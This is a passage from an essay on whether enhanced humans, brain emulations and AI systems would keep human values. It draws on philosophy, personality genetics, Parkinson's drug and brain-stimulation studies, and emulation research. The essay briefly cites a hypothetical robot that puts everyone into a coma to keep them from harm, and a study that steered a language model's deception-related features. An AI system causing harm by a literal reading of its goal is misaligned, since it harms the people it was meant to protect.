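The builders of an AI that cared only about prime numbers could know enough to stop. If the new beings turned out badly, nobody could easily end an experiment whose subjects no longer needed us.

### Could a mind be beyond all translation?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable mind makes no sense. In his view, an observer can count noises as speech only if they can say, at least roughly, what the noises mean. If nobody could ever interpret anything a being did, nothing would show that it had thoughts. Even disagreement requires common ground, since two people can argue about whether a whale is a fish only if they agree on a good deal about whales.

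Roden, in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, replies that the argument shows at most that alien posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not necessarily by us. That seems right. A proof that takes ten thousand years to read is still meaningful, though no living person will finish it. Roden also denies that human understanding has a fixed limit, because people can extend their minds with technology. Someone who could think both in sentences and without them might interpret between humans and posthumans. But she would no longer be quite like other humans, who would have to take her account on trust and would want to know whose concerns she had come to share.

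In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) takes a position on consciousness that resembles Davidson's on thought. He imagines an entity whose behaviour seems as complex as a whole society's but is so inscrutable that we can't conceive of a way to share a world with it. He would place it beside a brick on his chart of human-likeness and consciousness, because our concept of consciousness doesn't apply to it. The region for highly conscious minds that are not at all human-like is therefore empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability". Roden's reply also applies here, since the neighbours of such a mind may still be able to understand it even if we can't.

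### Strangers at the end of a chain

Neighbouring generations of minds can also understand each other even when the first and last cannot. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a single number measures how different two minds are, that each generation differs from the last by 0.3 in the same direction, and that recognition fails beyond 1. If the founders are generation 0, they would still recognise generation 3, which differs from them by 0.9, but not generation 4, which differs by 1.2. Every parent would still recognise its child, so the failure can't be traced to any single generation.

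Smaller steps only delay the first stranger. With steps of 0.15, it is generation 7, at a distance of 1.05. The direction of the steps matters more than their size. If each step of 0.3 went forwards or backwards at random, the typical (root-mean-square) distance after *n* generations would be 0.3 × √*n*, which doesn't pass 1 until generation 12.

The same arithmetic applies to one long life, so Bostrom's condition that changes be gradual isn't enough by itself to keep a person recognisable. The philosopher Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't connect a person's earlier and later selves for that long. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take hundreds of years, and that better memory would remove much of the problem. He also thinks it could be good to go on living and developing even if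 the connections eventually faded. He may be right, but this last point gives up the claim that the person at the end is still a continuation of the one who started.

Intermediate generations could help if they were still alive. Generation 2 is 0.6 away from both the founders and generation 4, so it could interpret between them, much like Roden's thinker with two formats.

Human history hasn't followed the illustration. Hoel describes the plaster bodies at Pompeii, some holding hands, and the town's jokes and election posters, and feels a connection between those people and us. Nearly 80 generations separate us from them, at 25 years each. If values had drifted 0.3 a generation in one direction, the distance would be about 23. Either cultural change is much smaller than 0.3 a generation, or it often reverses direction. One likely reason is that all those generations had much the same brain,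 which enhancement would change.

### Familiar speech and unfamiliar minds

Language models seem to upset the expected order, in which enhanced people would be the easiest new minds to recognise, copied brains the next easiest and trained AIs the hardest. A chatbot can discuss *Hamlet* with anyone, which Roden's thinkers without sentences could not. But Hoel writes that if an AI has no conscious experience, it appreciates Shakespeare no more than a wall on which someone has spray-painted "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE!"

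Shanahan considers language models, despite their fluency, more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat. Those animals share a biological heritage with us, and their bodies move through the same world as ours. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. An operator could pause it for a year between two tokens without changing the reply, which would be impossible with a child catching a ball.

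It is also unclear what a chatbot's "I" refers to. Shanahan lists several candidates, including the trained model, the running process that serves many users at once, and a single conversation. If a chatbot writes "I am still learning", "I" must refer to something larger than the conversation, because the model doesn't change during a conversation. If it denies having claimed to feel happiness, but made that claim in another conversation, "I" can only refer to the current one. Shanahan sees no need to choose between them. In the film *Her*, an AI called Samantha tells the man who loves her that she is holding 8,316 other conversations. The chatbots Shanahan describes are stranger than Samantha, because the instance talking to one user has no access to the other conversations.

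He limits this description to chatbots of early 2024, without tools, added reasoning or memory between conversations. Systems that remember earlier conversations are a little less fragmented, though an operator can still pause and copy them.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, gives a more definite answer about the "I" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026). He argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. The mechanics may be enough for interpreting a chatbot's behaviour. If a chatbot's quasi-desires reliably predict what it does next, users can reason about it much as they reason about a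 colleague.

Another approach treats the familiar speech as a performance. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing chatbots as playing characters, so that people could use everyday words for apparent deception or self-awareness without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this framing and adds that fluent human-like language isn't sufficient evidence of consciousness.

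*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment that complicates the role-play account. It adjusted internal features of a model that are linked to deception and role-play. By the paper's reasoning, if claims of experience were just a role, strengthening those features should produce more of them. Strengthening the features produced fewer claims, and suppressing them sharply increased the claims. This counts against the idea that the model makes such claims merely to please the user. It is much weaker evidence that the claims are true, because the model learned from text by people who nearly all believe they are conscious, and it might repeat that assumption without playing a role.

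Studies of the internal workings of large language models suggest that they are partly familiar and partly strange. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find that models have internal organisation that could support something like understanding, but also that they use many different kinds of mechanism in parallel, in a way that human thinking doesn't. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that models solve tasks once thought to require human-like cognition, but also fail in ways that show how their cognition differs from ours.

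*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if an AI matched a conscious human on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to attribute consciousness to one and not the other. Present chatbots are far from meeting that condition, even if their behaviour is convincing, because the measures would include the pausing, copying and internal differences just described.

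In conversation, at least, a language model's behaviour can be easier to read than an augmented human's, which reverses the expected order. The expected order holds for continuity, because an augmented grandson who has lost language is still a grandson. Shared concerns are the hardest to assess, because a model trained on millions of people's accounts of what they love can write about a user's sick mother as a kind friend would, whether or not anything in it aims at her recovery.

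## What human enhancement does to values

A woman who has an operation to raise her intelligence already cares about the kinds of things other people care about, such as a sick mother. Her friends will want to know whether she still has those concerns afterwards. Parents who select an embryo will worry about whether their child will develop the concerns that other children have.

People who prefer enhancement to AI often answer both worries by saying that a slightly changed human is still very nearly an ordinary human, and so should have very nearly human values.

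### The similarity argument

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, by the LessWrong author Kaarel (username kh), argues that somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will have pretty good values. The argument assumes that a mind's values vary fairly smoothly with how the mind is built, and that people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values. The note applies the same argument to humanity as a whole. It adds that, by the time AI reached any given level of ability, it would have changed what happens on Earth far more than human enhancement would have in reaching the same level.

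kh compares minds to arrows. People have drawn the target of "right values" largely around the spot where human arrows landed, so shooting similar arrows in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting it again. This makes the second assumption safer than it sounds, because the average human is bound to score well by a standard that humans drew around themselves. But murderers came from the same bow.

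The first assumption can be written as an inequality:

change in values ≤ *L* × change in makeup

Makeup here includes genes, brain and upbringing. The constant *L* is the largest change in values that one unit of change in makeup can cause. Suppose that two strangers typically differ by 1 in makeup and by 1 in values, and that an operation changes a woman's makeup by 0.2. If *L* is 2, her values move by at most 0.4, less than the usual gap between strangers. If *L* is 50, the limit is 10, which allows almost any change. A large *L* doesn't mean that enhancement damages values, but it does mean that a small change in makeup is no assurance of a small change in values.

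*L* also describes the worst case among the millions of ways a brain can change. Most of these changes might hardly affect its values, while a few might alter them drastically. No finite *L* would work at Sloman's discontinuities, where adding one part transforms a design. The argument therefore needs the total change to be small and values to be fairly insensitive to the particular kind of change that enhancement makes.

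Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that enhanced people would resemble us. kh imagines enhanced humans who build a state under a huge dome and make the world outside unlivable, killing everyone else. kh calls this very bad but "still a human future", and considers that pretty important, though the people outside the dome might disagree.

### What enhancement leaves in place

Benson-Tilsen has given concrete reasons to expect the change in makeup to be small. An enhanced human still has a childhood, a stomach, a body with human sensations and the empathy that is built into human brains. She also keeps her basal ganglia, deep structures that help the brain to choose actions and learn from rewards. In his view these are the things that determine human values, and enhancement only adjusts the person who has them. (A copied brain running as software may lack several of them, which is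 why he rates the danger of drift highest there.)

Her body also limits what she can do. Her skull restricts the size of her brain, and however clever she becomes, she has one pair of hands, one voice and attention for little more than one thing at a time. Benson-Tilsen adds that people can barely reprogram their own thinking. A mathematician can make a habit of checking borderline cases, but she can't reassign groups of neurons to a problem. She can change how the neurons themselves behave only by taking drugs, which are very imprecise.

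kh adds a genetic limit. The present gene pool holds a finite number of variants that raise intelligence, and writing a better learning method into the genome from scratch would be very hard. For some time, then, genetic enhancement could only recombine what humans already have. The children would also join existing schools, professions and communities, which pass on human values, and adults already know a good deal about raising children.

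The change in makeup could still be large by human standards. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of 7 SDs above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably none reached it. Benson-Tilsen has said he chose 7 SDs, or perhaps 8, rather than the largest possible gain because people at 6 SDs already exist and human development can probably stretch a little further. He is much less confident that it can stretch to 15.

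Extreme enhancement might affect behavior as well as health. A commenter who had read up on attempts to enlarge mouse brains told Benson-Tilsen about experiments that made neural stem cells divide more times than usual. The mice grew bigger but badly disordered brains and became unusually antisocial and aggressive, although mice normally like living in groups. The commenter concluded that pushing genes beyond the range found in living people would be a bad idea.

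Benson-Tilsen also discusses "Algernon's law", which holds that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change was useless or harmful for reproduction. A simple change that raised intelligence without any drawback should therefore already be common. But some drawbacks matter less now than they did in the past. A brain that burns more energy, for example, would have been a burden in a famine but is little trouble when food is plentiful. The hidden drawback of a change may not be physical, though. Weaker attachment to one's children would also have left a person with fewer descendants, and plentiful food wouldn't compensate for that weaker attachment.

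Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop frontier AI development, see enhancement as one way to produce researchers who could make a later AI safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Modestly enhanced people would also have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. They would need to be only a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, enough to notice reliably when they were fooling themselves, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

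Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They think such problems are manageable if the people being enhanced start out visibly altruistic, become smarter slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. A small team of adult volunteers might meet these conditions, but an embryo has no record of altruism to inspect. The first condition also conflicts with *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone because he thinks restricting it to good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

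In a comment on selecting people whose minds would then grow far more capable, Kaarel recommends looking for a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice and brought no reward. General kindness may be the wrong criterion, because a kind person without a specific commitment to existing people could come to adopt a moral theory under which those people's atoms are better used for something else.

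### Millidge's case from human nature

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose essay kh was answering, thinks human minds are a bad starting point. People have deep drives for self-preservation, pleasure, power and status, and these often conflict with their own ideas of goodness. Intelligent sociopaths can scheme, fake loyalty and carry out coups. Power and wealth tend to corrupt even people who began well. An enhanced person could therefore keep all their human values and still be dangerous, because those values may include a love of power.

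Millidge also argues that nobody has data on extremely intelligent people, because they are so rare that even a very large genetic study would include hardly any. Researchers would have to estimate the effects of genes from fairly ordinary people and assume that those effects stay the same at much higher levels of intelligence. He compares this to guessing what abilities an AI will gain when its developers make it ten times larger.

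Variation makes the problem worse. Engineers can copy a well-behaved AI exactly, but each enhanced child is a new person who might turn out well or badly, and Millidge suspects that even clones raised alike would differ. He asks what anyone could decently do if 10% of a group with IQs of 300 turned out to be sociopaths plotting to take over. (He also thinks that developers can inspect and correct an AI much more easily than a person, which is a separate argument about outside control.)

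Millidge also doubts that the brain supplies the values people most admire. He thinks selflessness and cooperation come mainly from culture, which passes them on through language, while the innate reward system produces more selfish desires. If he is right, the similarity argument is weaker, because having a human brain does less to guarantee those admired values. Enhanced children would also grow up in human culture, so they could still learn its values, but they might not accept what they were taught. Millidge points out that people often recognise a lesson as propaganda and learn the opposite, and a very clever child might do so earlier.

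One reader of kh's note would accept a group in which 1% were psychopaths, because the other enhanced people could deal with them, but considers 10% a bit high. The same reader would happily hand the future to about ten clones of themselves with health and intelligence raised by 2 to 4 SDs. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen makes the related point that if only a few people have access to enhancement, they may escape everyone else's control or start to deviate morally, whereas wide access also strengthens the majority who restrain wrongdoers. That majority is a good safeguard against fraud or a slow seizure of power, which others have time to notice, but a weaker one against someone who designs a plague, because that person needs to succeed only once.

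kh (2026), in *kh's shortform*, accepts that psychopaths might gain control and that people would have to deal with this. In the same discussion, one person wondered whether greater intelligence brings more desire for power. Another guessed that the opposite is slightly true on average, and had never heard a scientific or statistical argument for the worry.

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined studies of 162,636 people. Intelligence correlated at 0.20 with openness to experience and −0.09 with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. Its correlations with agreeableness and conscientiousness were close to zero. Within the ordinary range, then, more intelligent people seem to be about as kind and dutiful as others, judging by their questionnaire answers. But an effect too small to notice in that range could matter a great deal after a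 gain of 7 standard deviations in intelligence.

### What else changes when people select for intelligence

Animal breeders know that selecting for one trait tends to shift others, which they call a correlated response. One cause is that a single gene can affect several traits. The size of the shift in another trait, *V*, is:

shift in *V* = genetic correlation × (*h_V* / *h_I*) × shift in intelligence

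The shifts are in standard deviations. The genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits go together. *h_V* and *h_I* are the square roots of the heritability of *V* and of intelligence. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences.

As an invented example, let *V* be callousness, with a genetic correlation with intelligence of 0.1 in the harmful direction. Let *h_V* be 0.6 and *h_I* be 0.8, and suppose selection raises intelligence by 7 SDs.

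1. One SD of genetic difference is worth 0.8 SD of intelligence, so the gain requires 7 / 0.8 = 8.75 genetic SDs.
2. The genetic influences on callousness shift by 0.1 × 8.75 = 0.875 of their own SDs.
3. Each of those is worth 0.6 SD of callousness, so average callousness rises by 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 SD.

The average enhanced person would then be about as callous as someone who is now more callous than 70% of people, a difference that would hardly stand out in conversation. The share of extremely callous people would change much more. If callousness follows a bell curve, 0.13% of ordinary people are more than 3 SDs above the average. After the shift, that level is only 2.475 SDs above the new average, and 0.67% of people exceed it, about five times as many. Millidge estimates that spending on the scale of AI data centres could produce some 10 million enhanced people a year. About 67,000 of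 them would be extremely callous, compared with about 13,500 without the shift.

The result depends heavily on the correlation and on the size of the gain. This table keeps the same values of *h* and shows the share of people beyond the old 3 SD mark:

| Genetic correlation with callousness | Gain of 50 IQ points (3.33 SDs) | Gain of 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (smarter people less callous) | 0.06% | 0.02% |
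| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.30% | 0.67% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.7% |

A weak beneficial correlation would make extreme callousness rarer. With a harmful correlation of 0.3, a gain of 7 standard deviations would bring the share of extremely callous people close to the 10% that Millidge imagines, although the average person would still be nowhere near that callous.

Like Benson-Tilsen's estimate of possible IQ gains, the formula assumes that effects stay linear. But genes may interact, so a variant that is harmless alone could cause harm when combined with a thousand others. The formula also assumes that callousness will vary as much between people as it did before, but giving every child the same favourable variants might reduce that variation and leave fewer people at the extremes. Callousness might also rise or fall sharply at levels of intelligence that no one has yet reached.

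Genetic correlations can mislead for another reason. If clever people tend to marry kind people, their children inherit genes for both, and the two traits become genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022) argued in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* that such pairing explains a substantial part of some published estimates. If the correlation between intelligence and kindness arose only in this way, editing genes that affect intelligence would not change kindness.

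A clinic could select against callousness at the same time. An offsetting shift of half an SD is small compared with a gain of 7 SDs, but the clinic would have to know which variants to avoid.

### Measured genetic correlations

Researchers know least about the genetics of the personality traits closest to values. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* analyzed DNA from between 237,390 and 682,688 people, depending on the trait. It found 208 regions of the genome associated with neuroticism, but only three associated with agreeableness and two with conscientiousness. Neuroticism had the largest sample, which accounts for part of the gap. A genetic score can also use many variants too weak to identify individually. Even so, a clinic today would have much less genetic evidence for protecting kindness than for reducing anxiety.

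More is known about psychiatric disorders, where the results depend on which kind of intelligence researchers measure. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* separates fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which draws on acquired knowledge. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had negative genetic correlations with fluid ability and a reaction-time measure (−0.16 to −0.28), and positive ones with crystallised ability and a non-cognitive factor (0.11 to 0.15). Selecting embryos on a puzzle-solving score might therefore lower the risk of schizophrenia, while selecting on a vocabulary score might raise it.

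Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had negative genetic correlations with both kinds of ability and with the non-cognitive factor, ranging from −0.07 to −0.46. *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* also reports negative genetic correlations with intelligence and educational attainment. Autism had a positive genetic correlation with crystallised ability.

These correlations are fairly small, and several of them are welcome, but a gain of 7 SDs would magnify their effects. With the invented values of *h* used above, a correlation of 0.15 would produce a shift of about 0.8 SD. But the disorders are only loosely connected with values. For example, a father with ADHD may forget to collect his daughter from school and still love her as much as any parent.

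The components of a broad trait can correlate differently with other traits. Neuroticism overall correlates with slightly lower intelligence, but Hill, Weiss and colleagues (2019) found two narrower components of it whose genetic influences are associated with higher intelligence, better health and a longer life (*Genetic contributions to two special factors of neuroticism are associated with affluence*). Callousness might divide in a similar way. A gene that keeps a surgeon calm while she cuts into a patient may not make her indifferent to whether the patient lives.

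Without good genetic data, surveys of existing clever people are a reasonable first guide to how selecting for intelligence would affect personality. According to the review *Personality Genomics*, genetic correlations between traits often resemble the observed correlations, though in many cases the two differ considerably. The near-zero observed correlation between intelligence and agreeableness is therefore mildly reassuring about selection for intelligence, but it can't rule out a genetic correlation of 0.1.

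A child's values also depend on the people who wanted the child enhanced. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that the first parents to use the technology might be unusually overconfident and willing to break norms, or might want to recruit their children to a cause. Other people might persecute the children, who could become selfish or nihilistic in response. Society may also be worse at teaching ethics to such unfamiliar kinds of people and at noticing when they lie.

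He gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gains an adult's self-control, little harm follows. Without it, the result is a disaster, even though the child wants the same things as the day before. Greater ability can turn a once harmless fault into a serious danger without any drift in values.

### How much adults change anyway

Adults' values change without any enhancement, so studies of enhanced adults would need a baseline. Personality has been studied for longer than values have, and that research gives a rough idea of how much adults ordinarily change. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that tested the same people more than once. Over about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.54 at college age and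 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

A correlation *r* between two standardised scores implies a typical change of √(2 × (1 − *r*)) SDs. For the older group, whose correlation was 0.74, that is 0.72 SD in seven years, but some of this is measurement error. If the tests had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.74 / 0.8 = 0.925 and the typical change would be about 0.39 SD.

The hypothetical rise of 0.525 SD in callousness is therefore not much larger than how far a middle-aged person's standing on a trait may shift in seven ordinary years. But in ordinary life some people become a little kinder while others become a little more callous, so the proportion of extremely callous people stays about the same. Selection would push everyone towards callousness, which would increase that proportion.

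Some ordinary personality changes have a common direction. *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) pooled 92 longitudinal samples and found that people on average become more conscientious and emotionally stable as they age. Many people would have welcomed these changes beforehand, so the changes wouldn't count as drift.

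People tend to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger expected, in values as well as in personality and tastes. Some of this gap may come from memory, which can exaggerate how different we used to be. Still, a volunteer who promises that an enhancement operation won't change her values is making a kind of forecast that people often get wrong even about ordinary life.

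### Drugs, implants and injury

Nobody has given an adult an extra 30 IQ points, so the closest evidence comes from brains that medicine or accidents have altered in other ways. These cases also give some idea of how large *L* can be, because a small physical change to a brain sometimes greatly changes what the person pursues.

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients then develop impulse-control disorders. A careful accountant may start gambling away his pension, or someone who never cared for shopping may be unable to stop.

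Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, examined 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or binge eating in 13.6% of patients. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest. Because the study surveyed patients only once, it can't show whether the drug or the behaviour came first, and doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random.

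Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. Among patients without an impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken one. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. This makes the drugs a likely cause, but the 12.4% figure is uncertain because few patients had never taken one.

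It is harder to decide whether these patients' values changed. Many gamblers are horrified by what they are doing, and their considered choices still favour their families. The drug has strengthened their urge to gamble without changing their values. But if a patient happily defends the gambling and wants it to continue, their values have drifted by the standards they held before treatment. Someone who saw only the bank statements couldn't tell the two cases apart.

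Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a small region of the brain, has produced even more striking single cases. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and no great passion for music. Some months after the stimulation began, he came to love Johnny Cash and listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

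Leentjens and colleagues reported a more troubling case in 2004. Stimulation had relieved a Dutch patient's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Drugs didn't control the mania, and no stimulator setting relieved the Parkinson's without making him manic. Doctors turned the stimulator off, judged him competent to decide and asked him to choose. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on rather than bedridden at home with it off. Because he endorsed the change while the stimulator was off, it may not count as drift, even though it was enormous.

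Researchers dispute how common such changes are. For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006), Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. Nineteen described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves, although their movement had improved. In *Subjectively Perceived Personality and Mood Changes Associated with Subthalamic Stimulation* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2015), 6 of 27 patients noticed a change in their own personality, while 10 of 23 caregivers noticed one in the patient. Either caregivers see changes that patients miss, or they attribute to the device changes caused by the disease, altered medication or different relationships at home.

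Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) suspect that ethicists have greatly exaggerated the effect of deep brain stimulation (DBS) on personality. For *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, they reviewed more than 1,500 articles. Claims that stimulation changes personality, identity or the self had become more frequent in the theoretical literature, but very few first-hand studies supported them. The shortage of studies is a good reason not to quote any rate with confidence, but it doesn't show that the true rate is low, because it would also hide a common effect.

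Most of these treatments act on structures deep in the brain, which Benson-Tilsen considers especially important for values. Electrodes that linked distant areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, might affect values less. But injuries show that the cortex matters too. In *Frontal Lobe Injuries, Violence, and Aggression*, Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996) compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. Men with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes scored higher for aggression and violence than uninjured men or those with wounds elsewhere.

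Damage to the same region can also alter moral judgement more narrowly. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with such damage on both sides of the brain. One dilemma asks whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. The patients approved of such acts more often than 12 people with other brain injuries and 12 healthy people did. They gave normal answers to many questions that were less distressing, so an ordinary conversation about right and wrong might have revealed nothing unusual.

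Brain damage seems to do more harm when it happens before a child has learned any morals. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered frontal injuries before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. They also reasoned about morality like much younger children, whereas people who suffer similar injuries as adults can usually still explain the moral rules they fail to follow.

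Two cases are very few, and a damaged brain is not an enhanced one, but they suggest that a change present throughout childhood can prevent values from forming, whereas an adult has at least learned them already. Benson-Tilsen's favoured method, choosing the genes of embryos, affects people throughout childhood. But it can use variants that living people already carry, so researchers can study how those people turned out before anyone combines the variants in a child.

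## Copied brains running as software

If a scan of a sixty-year-old teacher's brain is good enough, the software is already shaped by her upbringing, friendships and regrets, so nobody has to raise the copy and hope that it develops decent values. Copying errors, or what people do with the copy afterwards, could still damage its values.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a program that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a program that only matches the outputs a simulation. The difference matters for values because a program that only reproduces the teacher's usual behaviour may act quite unlike her in a situation she never faced.

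### Scanning, modelling and running

Scanning a human brain with an electron microscope would require cutting it into some 30 to 40 million slices, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. The images show the shape of each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, but different receptor proteins look the same. Receptors determine how a neuron responds to chemicals such as dopamine, so if a scan missed those in the brain's reward system, the copy might have different urges from the original, much as dopamine drugs seem to change urges in some Parkinson's patients. Another technique swells the tissue and uses fluorescent labels to show receptors, but it shows only the ones researchers labeled. Scanning destroys the brain, so they can't scan it again for receptors they missed.

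Engineers then need rules for how neurons behave, including the slow processes that scientists barely understand. Connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours or weeks, but microscopy sharp enough to show synapses destroys the tissue, so it can't track changes in a single synapse. The memo argues that personality is sensitive to these slow rules, since antidepressants alter how people process emotion. It predicts that a copy with slightly wrong rules would be "recognizably similar" to the original but would diverge from it, much as if the copy were on long-term medication.

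A scanning error would make the teacher's copy different from her on its first day. Errors in the rules for how its connections slowly change are harder to catch, because the copy could pass every test that day and still drift over the following months. Engineers could prevent this drift by freezing all the connections, but the copy couldn't then learn or form memories, and its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes.

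The copy also needs a body, real or simulated, to supply sights, sounds and hormones. If the simulated body left out the hormones involved in affection, the teacher might remember being fond of her pupils but gradually stop caring about them.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates emulation highest for value drift, though he admits that the numbers in his comparison are made up. One of his two reasons is that the deep brain structures he considers especially important for values vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modeling them would take more scientific work. A hurried team might therefore produce a copy that reasons well but has crude motives.

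He also expects engineers to copy what they can and fill the gaps with whatever works. For these parts of the copy, the engineers' tests would take the place of the parents and friends who shape a child's values. If the tests check only whether the copy can hold a conversation and do algebra, the engineers will accept settings that pass, even if the copy no longer loves the teacher's brother. Recordings of her living brain would help, because engineers could reject settings that didn't reproduce them. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual cells to cover only a small part of larger brains for the foreseeable future.

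### What researchers have emulated so far

No one has emulated a mammal's brain. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from the 2026 memo, plus the standard count for the worm.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete for nearly four decades | Reproduce basic movement, with fixed connections and no learning |
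| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Several complete adult brains | Reproduce the known activity of some circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | None of a whole brain | No emulation |
| Human | About 86 billion | None of a whole brain | Run 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real speed |

The worm model doesn't copy any particular worm, and nobody has emulated a whole fly. Researchers therefore haven't been able to test whether an individual's preferences survive copying, even in an insect. Recording is another obstacle, because no method has captured every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once.

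The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so human emulation requires mapping to become much cheaper still. Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less.

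In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that if such a small emulation succeeds, the first convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human model could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. The 2026 memo points out that even then, Schons seems to have in mind a generic brain with frozen connections, which wouldn't preserve anybody's personality.

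### Starting with a decent person

A faithful copy of a brain, if engineers could make one, would have a great advantage over an AI designed from nothing, because nobody would have to work out everything humans care about and put it into code. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes a method he calls augmentation, which starts with a creature whose motives are already desirable and makes it smarter. He uses the word for software copies as well as living people.

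That would be a relief, because such code is very hard to get right. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher imagines a robot that is ordered to let no human come to harm and responds by putting everyone into an artificial coma. A copy of the teacher would need no rule against this, because she would know that a child in a coma is missing her life. She would also know thousands of similar things that no programmer would think to write down.

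According to the reading group's summary, emulations are likely to have human desires "at least at the start". Danaher adds that greater intelligence could later magnify an existing flaw, so enhancing Florence Nightingale might be wonderful and enhancing Hitler a nightmare. Enhancement could also corrupt someone good. A superintelligent Nightingale might conclude that human life does more harm than good and ought to end. The Hitler case requires no value drift, but Nightingale's values would have drifted if that conclusion would have horrified her before she was enhanced, even if she reached it by her own reasoning.

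Danaher adds that developers may not have much choice about whether to use augmentation. If emulation turned out to be the only way to create a superintelligent mind, augmentation would be the only way to choose its motives. If developers reach superintelligence with designed AI, augmentation won't be available.

### The improvement dilemma

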